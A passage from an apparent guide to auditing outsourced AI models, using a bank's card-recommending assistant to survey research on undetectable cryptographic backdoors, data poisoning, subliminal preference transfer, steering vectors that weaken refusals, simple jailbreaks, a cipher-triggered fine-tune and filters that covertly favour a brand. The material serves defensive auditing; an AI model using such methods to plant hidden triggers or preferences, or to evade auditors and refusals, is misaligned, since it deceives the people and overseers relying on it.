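A computer that tested a billion billion prompts a second would need about 10⁷⁶ seconds to test every 20-token prompt. The universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, and real prompts are often much longer. Every practical audit therefore relies on a sample of prompts or on a shortcut through the model's internals. Cryptographers have proved that no such shortcut exists for some models.

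### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the founding results. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it, and sells this service to applicants.

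The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one in a reasonable time without the secret key. The company builds this check into the model. On almost every input the check fails and the model answers normally. When an input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the company wants.

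Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. If it holds, an efficient algorithm that can query both the original and the altered model has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

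No amount of testing can therefore prove to the bank that a supplier's model has no hidden condition. Keeping the base model for comparison doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the auditor has both models. But the theorem doesn't rule out detecting the 4-point preference. To earn money from ordinary customers, a preference has to change the answers they get, and the bank can count those answers. A signature is profitable only if someone, such as a comparison website that fills in applications for customers, can put it into the prompt.

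More training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it. The rebuilt network has one more layer, so a bank that required the base model's exact architecture would notice.

An auditor who reads the weights might also find the signature checker, which this construction does not hide. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which the auditor has all the weights and the training data and still can't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This theorem covers only two kinds of small network, each with a single hidden layer that starts from random numbers. The developer uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure, but replaces those random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern.

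For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same problems being hard. For the other kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data. A fast method for either problem would remove the guarantee for the corresponding kind of network.

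### Extensions to deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to networks with many layers and to auditors with unlimited computing power. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m and never changes during training.
2. In the remaining layers, small changes in the input cannot cause very large changes in the output, or the reverse.
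3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The theorem limits the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two training procedures give to any outcome. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is at most √(m/n). If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, this limit is 0.1. An auditor who received an honest or a backdoored model with equal probability could then identify it correctly at most 55% of the time, however long they studied the weights.

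The backdoor is a secret list of numbers. Adding it to any input produces a very different input that gets almost the same output, so two dissimilar loan applications could receive the same decision. Networks of this kind that were trained honestly also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently without the secret. An auditor who found such a pair by brute force would not have shown that anyone planted a backdoor.

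Other extensions come closer to the models that people use. Khilar cites Choudhary and colleagues, who made concealed changes to pre-trained image classifiers undetectable to efficient auditors. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that covers some language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. The method is far too slow for practical use, and the theorem requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits.

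None of these white-box theorems covers a corrective fine-tune of an ordinary language model. Two of them depend on secretly choosing random numbers at the start of training, but a fine-tune starts from weights that the bank already has. If the supplier replaced the first layer, the bank would see the difference at once. A LoRA adapter usually starts with random numbers in one of its two matrices, but training changes them, and the theorems don't address that case. The theorems therefore give more reason to doubt a base model from an untrusted source than to doubt a correction to a trusted one.

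### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game about functions that answer yes or no. The attacker chooses a function f and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. They change f so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must work out which.

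With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. The rules "approve anyone who earns more than some amount" have dimension 1. One of them can approve or reject any single applicant, but none can reject the richer of two applicants and approve the poorer. The same dimension determines how many examples somebody needs to learn a function from the class.

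The formula shows that rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing, are the easiest to catch in use. The defender learns from random examples what the function normally does, predicts its answer to a new input and raises an alarm if the actual answer differs. When the trigger is rare, altered inputs seldom appear among the examples, so they seldom mislead the prediction. But large language models are extremely flexible. If a model's dimension, which measures this flexibility, were ten billion, the guarantee would be useful only for backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in ten billion.

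Limits on the defender's computing time also matter. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently protect any efficiently learnable class of functions, and some classes that are not efficiently learnable. For decision trees, when all inputs are equally likely, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. For general circuits of moderate size, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can be guaranteed to work for networks in general.

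Unlike the defender in this game, the bank still has the original model. It can run both models on each application and flag any difference that goes beyond the declared change. This would expose a signature hidden in an application the first time it changed a recommendation, but it requires running two models instead of one. The check doesn't work where the declared change allows the new answer, and it can't detect the 4-point preference from a single recommendation.

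### Behaviour that ordinary training installs

Most suppliers don't write cryptographic circuits into weights. They train on examples, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limits what they can hide. Suppose the supplier marks each training example according to whether it meets a hidden condition, and these labels are the only way that the condition influences the training. Let S be the set of labelled examples and Train(S) the resulting model. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M shows the hidden behaviour on input x, and 0 otherwise. Then

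h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a test for the hidden condition that is exactly as accurate as the backdoor. The supplier has, in effect, taught the model to recognise the condition. An auditor with as many labelled examples, drawn from the same source, could repeat the training and obtain an equally good test. If the condition is too hard for the auditor to learn, it was also too hard for the supplier to install.

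Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one experiment, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models with 85% to 93%. In the other experiment, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Neither the backdoored models nor the auditor's did better than chance on new lists, although the backdoored models memorised most of their training examples.

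The weak point is that the auditor needs examples. The theorem covers reconstructing a backdoor's condition from known cases, not discovering that the backdoor exists, and a bank that suspects a backdoor may not have a single case. Half of all lists in these experiments met the condition, but a real trigger could be extremely rare.

Kaneko also tested an auditor who had to collect examples by running an existing search method on the backdoored model. When the trigger was one or two phrases, this auditor needed no more examples than one who knew the correct labels. With three to eight phrases, all of which had to be present, the auditor needed about three times as many. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

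If the supplier hands over its training data, the bank has the examples the theorem requires. It could then learn which applications trigger the behaviour, provided it could tell the triggered examples from the rest. Without the data, the bank knows from the theorem only that a solution exists.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the supplier edited the weights directly or let the hidden condition influence anything besides the labels. Kaneko points out that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these methods. The bank can't assume that weights came from ordinary training just because the supplier calls them a fine-tune. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training run itself, including the source of its random numbers.

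## Checking steering vectors and filters

Unlike a fine-tune, a steering vector or a filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the bank can use a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that the weights match the base model's. Any change in behavior must then come from the vector or filter, or from the code that applies it.

### How developers make a steering vector

The usual method compares a model's activations on pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use multiple-choice questions. They run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer, and record one layer's activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

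v = (1/n) Σ [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, opposite answer)]

When the model runs, software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + m v

The multiplier m sets the strength of the steering vector. Setting it to zero restores the base model exactly, and a negative value should push the behaviour in the opposite direction.

Suppose the bank's supplier writes questions about two applicants with identical finances and different names, each with one answer that recommends the same card to both applicants and one that does not. If activations had only three numbers, the differences between the two answers' activations might be (10, 2, 1) for one question and (10, 2, −1) for another, which average to (10, 2, 0). The first number could represent equal treatment, and the second could represent the favoured card if the equal answer always recommended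 it. A brand preference can therefore get into a vector through the supplier's examples, by accident or on purpose.

If the supplier gives the bank the questions, the bank can count the cards in the equal answers and recompute the vector. Recomputing it requires only averaging, not training, so the result should match the supplier's vector apart from rounding.

### Taking the vector apart

Let u be the direction for equal treatment and w the direction for the favoured card, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The supplier's vector is then v = 10u + 2w, and its cosine with the declared direction is

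10 / √(10² + 2²) ≈ 0.98

At a cosine of 0.98, the undeclared part is still a fifth as strong as the declared part. Its effect on the answers could be more or less than a fifth of the declared part's effect, because a model can be more sensitive to one direction than another. A shift of only 0.23 in one logit is enough to raise the card's share from 20% to 24%.

The bank can find out whether the extra part matters only by testing behaviour. It can add 10u alone, 2w alone, and then both to the base model's activations, computing each card's probability from the logits each time. If 2w alone raises the favoured card's probability to 24%, the bank has found the cause and can keep 10u.

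In practice, the bank would have to estimate u from its own questions. Even if the supplier is honest, its questions and the bank's never give exactly the same vector, so subtracting the bank's estimate from the supplier's vector always leaves a remainder. The bank should therefore make several vectors from different sets of questions and measure how much they usually differ. These vectors serve the same purpose as clean reference fine-tunes.

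The bank can also vary the vector's strength, m. If the favoured card's share climbs steadily as m rises from zero, the vector is causing the climb. The bank may even find a strength that makes the advice equal and barely changes the card's share. It should also read the code that applies the vector, since a few extra lines could apply it only to certain customers.

### How steering one behaviour moves others

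A vector with no hidden part can still have side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviours, such as giving examples and disclosing uncertainty, and made a steering vector for each. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. The researchers tested each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

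The results form a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a steered behaviour i, each column a measured behaviour j, and each entry is

M_ij = average change in the score for j per unit of steering towards i

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over a vector's usable range of strengths, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points. In a small control test, random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. An arbitrary w would therefore probably have little effect, but one derived from examples about a card might have a much larger one.

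A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Steering made answers either fuller, with more examples and initiative, or terser. A fairness vector made in good faith might well lengthen the bank's answers too.

The side effects often depended on which of two traits was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it cannot predict both results. Across the three models, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

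Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects using only text from the unsteered model. They fitted a matrix W that predicts how a push at the steered layer will look four or five layers later, and a probe r_j that recognises behaviour j there. The forecast is the dot product

(W v_i) · r_j

A positive value means that steering towards i should increase j. Among the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts, the sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The cosine's sign was right 66% to 75% of the time among the cases it flagged, and the gap between the two methods could be due to chance. But the forecast needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, not the working steering vector that the cosine requires. The forecasts ranked a new vector's side effects only roughly, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.39.

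The 67 behaviours did not include brand preferences. The bank could train a probe for each of its five cards and use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but it would still have to run the tests.

### Steering and refusals

The best-studied side effect is a change in how readily a model refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. They also tried simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals. One told the model to begin its reply with a set phrase, and another forbade apologies and disclaimers. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4% of harmful requests succeeded without steering, 42% with steering towards "self-awareness", and 80% with a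 simple jailbreak added to that steering.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' overlap with a refusal direction, which they calculated by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. For the set-phrase attack, a vector's cosine similarity with this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect in five of the six models. Yet removing the overlapping part of the vectors undid only about 15% to 25% of the change in most models.

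Ong and colleagues found no useful link between this cosine and the measured effect on refusals. They used different models and tested borderline requests instead of jailbreaks, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, the bank shouldn't approve a vector on the grounds that it is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction.

Even a steering vector for formatting can weaken a model's refusals. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering a model to answer in JSON, a structured data format, raised the success rate of one automated attack from 20% to 26%. Steering it to be more compliant raised the rate to 34%.

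Some developers add the vector only while they fine-tune the model, then remove it. Adding a vector for hallucination during training, for instance, is meant to spare the weights from learning to hallucinate. This is called preventative steering, and its effects end up in the weights, where an auditor can't switch them off. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that encourages hallucination and measured how many harmful requests succeeded afterwards:

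| Model | Trained without the vector | Trained with the vector at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The models still scored at least 70% for hallucination, so the vector changed refusals more than the fault it was meant to prevent. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 points as the researchers varied the vector's strength, so that test would not have revealed the change in refusals. The side effect was welcome here, perhaps because the vector offset damage that the training data had done to refusals. With a sycophancy vector in the larger Qwen model, one safety test showed no change, another showed a small improvement, and a third showed compliance with unsafe requests rising from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but an auditor who used only one of these tests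 could have reached a different conclusion depending on which they chose.

Instructing a model in its prompt may work as well as using a steering vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models using eleven measures of side effects. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects, and no method was clearly better overall than prompting. Anyone can read a prompt, so the bank has reason to ask its supplier why a prompt would not be enough.

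### Vectors that push the wrong way

An auditor might try to label an unknown vector by finding texts whose activations point the same way. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) show in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* that such a label can have the wrong sign. They studied attention heads, which move information between tokens, and used AUC to measure how well each vector detected a concept. AUC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

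In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector for wealth-seeking had an AUC of 0.97. Adding it made the model's answers steadily less wealth-seeking, and subtracting it made them more so. The researchers found such inverted vectors in all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. They selected the clearest cases, so their results don't show how common inversion is.

Steering with an inverted vector also tends to make later attention heads respond as if the concept were absent. Torop and colleagues used this response to classify 90 selected vectors as normal or inverted with 82% accuracy. Reversing the apparently inverted vectors in an established steering method improved results in 27 of 30 experiments.

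A vector that matches text about the favoured card might push the assistant away from that card, and one that matches text about a rival card might push it towards the rival. To find out what a vector does, the bank has to add it to the model's activations and count how often the assistant recommends each card.

### Filters that block and filters that rewrite

Filters that block answers and filters that rewrite them can both favour a brand, even if the model is neutral.

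Suppose the model recommends each of the five cards equally often, and a filter blocks a share b of the answers that recommend one of the favoured card's four rivals. After each block, the software asks the model for a new answer until one passes. The favoured card's share of the delivered answers is

0.2 / [0.2 + 0.8(1 − b)]

With b at about 21%, this comes to 24%. The filter stops one draft in six, and customers notice at most a short delay. The rule doesn't have to mention a brand. If only the rivals charge an annual fee, blocking some answers that mention annual fees would have a similar effect and could be mistaken for quality control.

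In *PILA*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a rewriting filter for advertising by training small Qwen models to insert an ad into a finished answer. The filter needs only the user's question, the answer and the details of the ad, so it can work with any model. The researchers tested it with seven commercial models, including GPT-5.4. An operator can make the ads more prominent by amplifying the difference between the trained filter and its untrained version, much as auditors amplify the difference between a corrected model and its base.

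Other software intervenes while the model is writing. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) acts only after the model has begun an advertiser's name by itself, then raises the logits of the tokens that would complete the name. If two of the bank's cards had names that began with "First National", such software could make the assistant more likely to name the sponsored one. An auditor who examined the model's files would find the weights, activations and logits unchanged. To catch this, the bank has to compare the answers its customers get with answers it generates from the files itself.

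### Testing a filter

A filter takes text and returns a decision or text, so an auditor can test it without the model. The bank can collect real answers, make five copies of each that differ only in the card's name, and compare how often the filter blocks the answers for each card. The bank should also vary the fees and other terms, in case the filter's rule depends on them.

Filters differ in how much their output reveals. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes four systems that screen text for harmful content. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each category, and each user decides what score leads to a block. Google's ShieldGemma gives the probability that a text breaks a policy the user writes in the prompt. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 names the category of harm, while WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives only yes-or-no verdicts. The bank could use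 scores to detect a small bias against one card even if no answer crossed the threshold, but it would need many more answers to detect the bias from yes-or-no verdicts.

Testing the filter alone doesn't show how often the model writes the texts the filter blocks. For example, a filter that stops any answer promising "guaranteed approval" treats all five cards alike when the bank swaps their names. But if the model uses that phrase mainly for one card, the filter will mainly block answers about that card. The bank should also send the same enquiries through the whole system with the filter on and off.

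Logs can provide the same evidence from real customers, provided they include the blocked drafts. For the filter that blocks 21% of the rivals' answers, 1,200 drafts would look like this:

| | Drafts | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured card | 240 (20%) | 0 | 240 (24%) |
| Four rivals together | 960 (80%) | 200 | 760 (76%) |

A log of delivered answers alone would show the 24% but not the reason for it. To check a rewriting filter, the bank needs each answer from before and after the rewrite, so that an ordinary text comparison can show every insertion. The supplier usually keeps the logs, so the bank should send enquiries of its own and check that the log records them correctly.

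An auditor with only chat access has to infer the filter from its effects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes errors, where no answer arrives, from canned refusals, where identical wording recurs across many answers. It also counts the omission of critical facts as a softer form of censorship. A card that is always missing from a list of suitable ones would be such an omission. But the auditor can't tell from an omission whether the model or a filter is responsible.

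Filters that treat companies differently already exist, though the known cases look political or accidental. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models from several countries on questions about annual reports. Eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, and the other models never refused. One of the eight, Kimi K2.6, refused questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, Industrial Bank, Ralph Lauren and Nintendo when the researchers used it through its native service. The Nintendo refusals appear to be mistakes, since the company's report contains nothing politically sensitive. Refusals depended on the access route as well as the model, so the bank should test the route its customers use.

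A filter can also change after the audit. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites AI Watchman, a 2025 study that tracked refusals over time and detected unannounced policy changes. The bank could check for such changes by repeating a fixed set of enquiries every week.

### Detecting inserted advertisements

An auditor who can't get the original answers can train a detector to look for advertising in the rewritten ones. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested whether such detectors still work when the advertiser changes style. They trained several on a public collection of search-engine answers, some of which contained ads written by language models. The reference test set had 1,904 answers with ads. The researchers then told newer models to write subtle ads for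 the same products in the same answers, using either emotional or rational appeals.

A small detector called MiniLM, which reads pairs of sentences, caught 1,785 of the 1,904 ads in the reference set but only 1,355 of the subtle emotional ones. Larger detectors lost much less:

| Detector | Reference ads caught | Subtle emotional ads caught | Subtle rational ads caught | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
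|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each token | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% | about 0.2% |
| MiniLM, reads pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 71.2% | 62.7% | about 1% |
| Random forest, uses word lists | 91.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% | about 5% |

The random forest, the kind of simple classifier that could easily run on a customer's own phone, missed more than half of the subtle ads. The bank has the resources to run ModernBERT, but even that detector was tested only against advertisers who changed their style without checking their ads against it. Its 99% score may not hold against a supplier who checks.

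These detectors also look for added promotional text, which selective blocking does not produce. An answer that recommends the favoured card may be exactly what the neutral model wrote, because the bias comes from blocking other answers. Heineking and colleagues suggest that ads may also be harder to find when software shifts token probabilities throughout an answer instead of inserting a passage, but they tested only inserted ads.

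### Errors in safety filters already in use

A filter can treat customers unequally even if nobody designed it to discriminate. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which classifiers mistook African American English for hate speech, or flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Jewish". If the bank put such a filter in front of its assistant, some customers might get no advice, even if the model itself had become fair.

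Newer filters have similar problems. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. No system's decisions reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language from Black communities. When the researchers added definitions to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions, so rewriting the policy may not correct the errors.

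Filters also give different results on the same text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three of them on 257,210 sentences that had already passed other filters used to clean training data. The number they marked unsafe ranged from 3,921 (1.5%) to 10,800 (4.2%). Replacing one safety filter with another is therefore itself a substantial change, even if the supplier calls it routine maintenance.

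This evidence is limited for the bank's purposes. The audits used public datasets, mostly of social media text, and none tested for commercial favouritism. They also don't show how filters behave at the thresholds a particular company chose, which only someone with access to its system can measure.

The bank could apply a method from research on image generators to its customers' enquiries. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests whether safety filters penalise dialect by comparing each prompt in standard English with a dialect version. The control, which resembles the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used, is a copy of the standard prompt with random typos added until it differs from the original about as much as the dialect version does.

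## Checking the training data and the training run

The checks so far examine a finished model, vector or filter. If the supplier hands over its training data, the bank can also check that the examples teach only the declared change, and then that training on those examples alone produced the weights it received.

### An agent that reads the data

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a similar problem, because a customer can upload examples that remove the model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent can read individual examples, request a summary of the whole set, question both models and run Python code. It can also send the models 330 harmful requests and adapt them to what it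 found in the data, for instance by adding a suspected trigger. It then assigns a risk score from 0 to 10.

The agent audited each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times. Ordinary content filters had passed all the training data. One fine-tune had taught the model a cipher, and the model answered dangerous requests only when they were written in that cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three training examples, sent both models an encoded request and decoded the harmful reply.

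| What the agent could use | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data, one example at a time | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

These rates are unstable, because a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes. With all the tools, a threshold strict enough to avoid that one false alarm cut detection to 6.2%. An agent that reviewed ten earlier audit reports, with access to the data and both models, detected 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

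Some of the high scores for harmless fine-tunes reflected real but unintended side effects that the agent had found. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests.

The hardest fine-tune to detect used only number sequences written by a misaligned model. When the agent did flag it, this was often because it mistakenly found the phrase "give only the numbers" suspicious.

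None of the eight attacks promoted a product, and the agent's instructions concerned safety, so the bank would have to give the agent the declared change and ask what else the data would train the model to do. To find out whether the data recommends one card slightly too often, the bank should count the recommendations with a script. If 1,000 examples recommend a card, and the base model recommends the favoured one 20% of the time on the same prompts, the expected count is 200. Chance would rarely move it by more than 25, so a count of 240 would stand out. The bank needs the examples themselves for this, and the summaries of training data that some laws require would not be enough.

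### Advertisements in a few examples

The person who plants a preference may be a contractor who wrote a small part of the data. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* by adding 25 biased examples to a model's training data, 0.25% of the total. They then used that model as a teacher, training a second model, the student, on its answers. This method, called distillation, is a common way to make a small model from a large one.

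In one example, a customer complains that a glass broke and cut their feet. The student model summarises the review accurately, then suggests looking for a more reliable product at "Gibble Shopping". When the planted examples targeted a single task, the teacher model gave biased answers on that task 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. When they were meant to spread the bias widely, the student showed it about 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks that neither had trained on.

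Chaudhari and colleagues found that filters for improbable text, bias detectors and language models acting as graders were insufficient defences. A fluent advertisement contains little improbable text to filter out, and bias detectors mostly check for toxic or prejudiced language.

Reading a sample by hand would probably fail too. An auditor who read 100 of 10,000 examples would have only a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 25 planted ones. A 95% chance would require reading about 1,130. In the secret loyalty study, 100 examples were enough because the planted ones were more common and one was blatant.

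If the supplier used a teacher, the bank will receive the teacher's answers, not the 25 examples that corrupted it. This makes a bias aimed at one task easier to find by inspection, because most of the teacher's answers on that task contain the advertisement. If the bias is meant to spread across tasks, the number of advertisements in the data could be a poor guide to how many the student will write.

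### A preference hidden in numbers

Counting works only if the preference leaves something to count. Subliminal learning, the effect that produced the cat-loving model in the Diff Mining tests, leaves no words to count. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
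2. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student was the same base model without the instruction.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student named cats more often than before, although its training data contained no words about animals.

The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same weights. The instruction to love cats makes the teacher slightly more likely to write certain digits. Training the student to match those digits adjusts weights that also affect what it writes about animals. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when training excluded the few tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differed.

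This explanation requires the two models to share a starting point, and early results were consistent with it. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers written by GPT-4o, the preference barely transferred.

Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. It was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate rank and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before this training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with a rank-32 adapter, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the training system prompt, but only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. The bank should therefore test its assistant with both the prompt the supplier used in training and the one its customers will get.

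But "artifact" may be too strong a word. Suppliers routinely use LoRA adapters, and Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model paraphrase text without changing its meaning. The teacher had a preference for a particular animal, and training a student model on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, despite strict filtering for accuracy. The preference transferred even when the text explicitly contradicted it.

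In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to pass on a preference for tigers in the same way, and traced the effect to a single vector in the model's activations. An auditor who finds nothing in the data may therefore still find the preference by comparing activations, as the Activation Difference Lens did with the cat-loving model.

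### Data that passes every filter

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bank can't make itself safe by insisting that an unrelated model write the examples, although the need for a shared starting point suggests it could. The experiment also resembles the bank's problem more closely, because the data does what it is declared to do, which is teach a model to give shorter answers. But the data also gives the model a liking for a particular person, country or religion that the examples don't appear to mention.

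The preference passed between models from different companies, including from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Models trained on comparable clean data almost never named the target as their favourite. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 did after training on data from Gemma 3:

| Hidden preference | After removing 10% of examples at random | After filtering by an informed judge | After another model paraphrased every answer |
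|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed judge was a language model that was told the target and exactly how the researchers had made the data. It still flagged no more than 5.8% of the examples in any of the four sets, about the same share as in clean data. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer.

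Asking the finished model simple questions worked better. When the researchers asked about its favourite things, a judge noticed something odd in 100% of the tests on models that always preferred Reagan, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri's scores barely differed between the two. The questions worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. The secret loyalty study had the opposite result, so the bank has reason both to read the data and to question the model.

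If a teacher wrote the examples while following an instruction, the examples should in theory identify that instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method called SALVE that recovers the instruction as readable text. In the standard number experiment, SALVE reliably produced prompts that named the hidden trait, sometimes even when the student had not picked it up. The bank could run SALVE on the supplier's data and on clean examples written by its own staff, to see whether a card's name appears only in the prompts recovered from the supplier's data.

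Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, seems less promising for checking the training data. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it does not reliably filter out subliminal learning.

Inspection can therefore show that data is bad but can't prove that it is harmless. The bank could keep the supplier's prompts and use a model it trusts to write new answers, but then it would be doing much of the supplier's work itself.

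### Training the model again

Harmless data reassures the bank only if the supplier actually trained on it. The most direct check is to repeat the fine-tune with the same base model, data and settings, and compare the results.

The two sets of weights will probably not be identical, even if the supplier is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each small number disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order on each run. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over thousands of training steps. Using the same hardware, software and random seed, with settings that fix the order of operations, can make the runs match exactly. Without these controls, a mismatch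 between fingerprints of the weights is not evidence that the supplier was dishonest.

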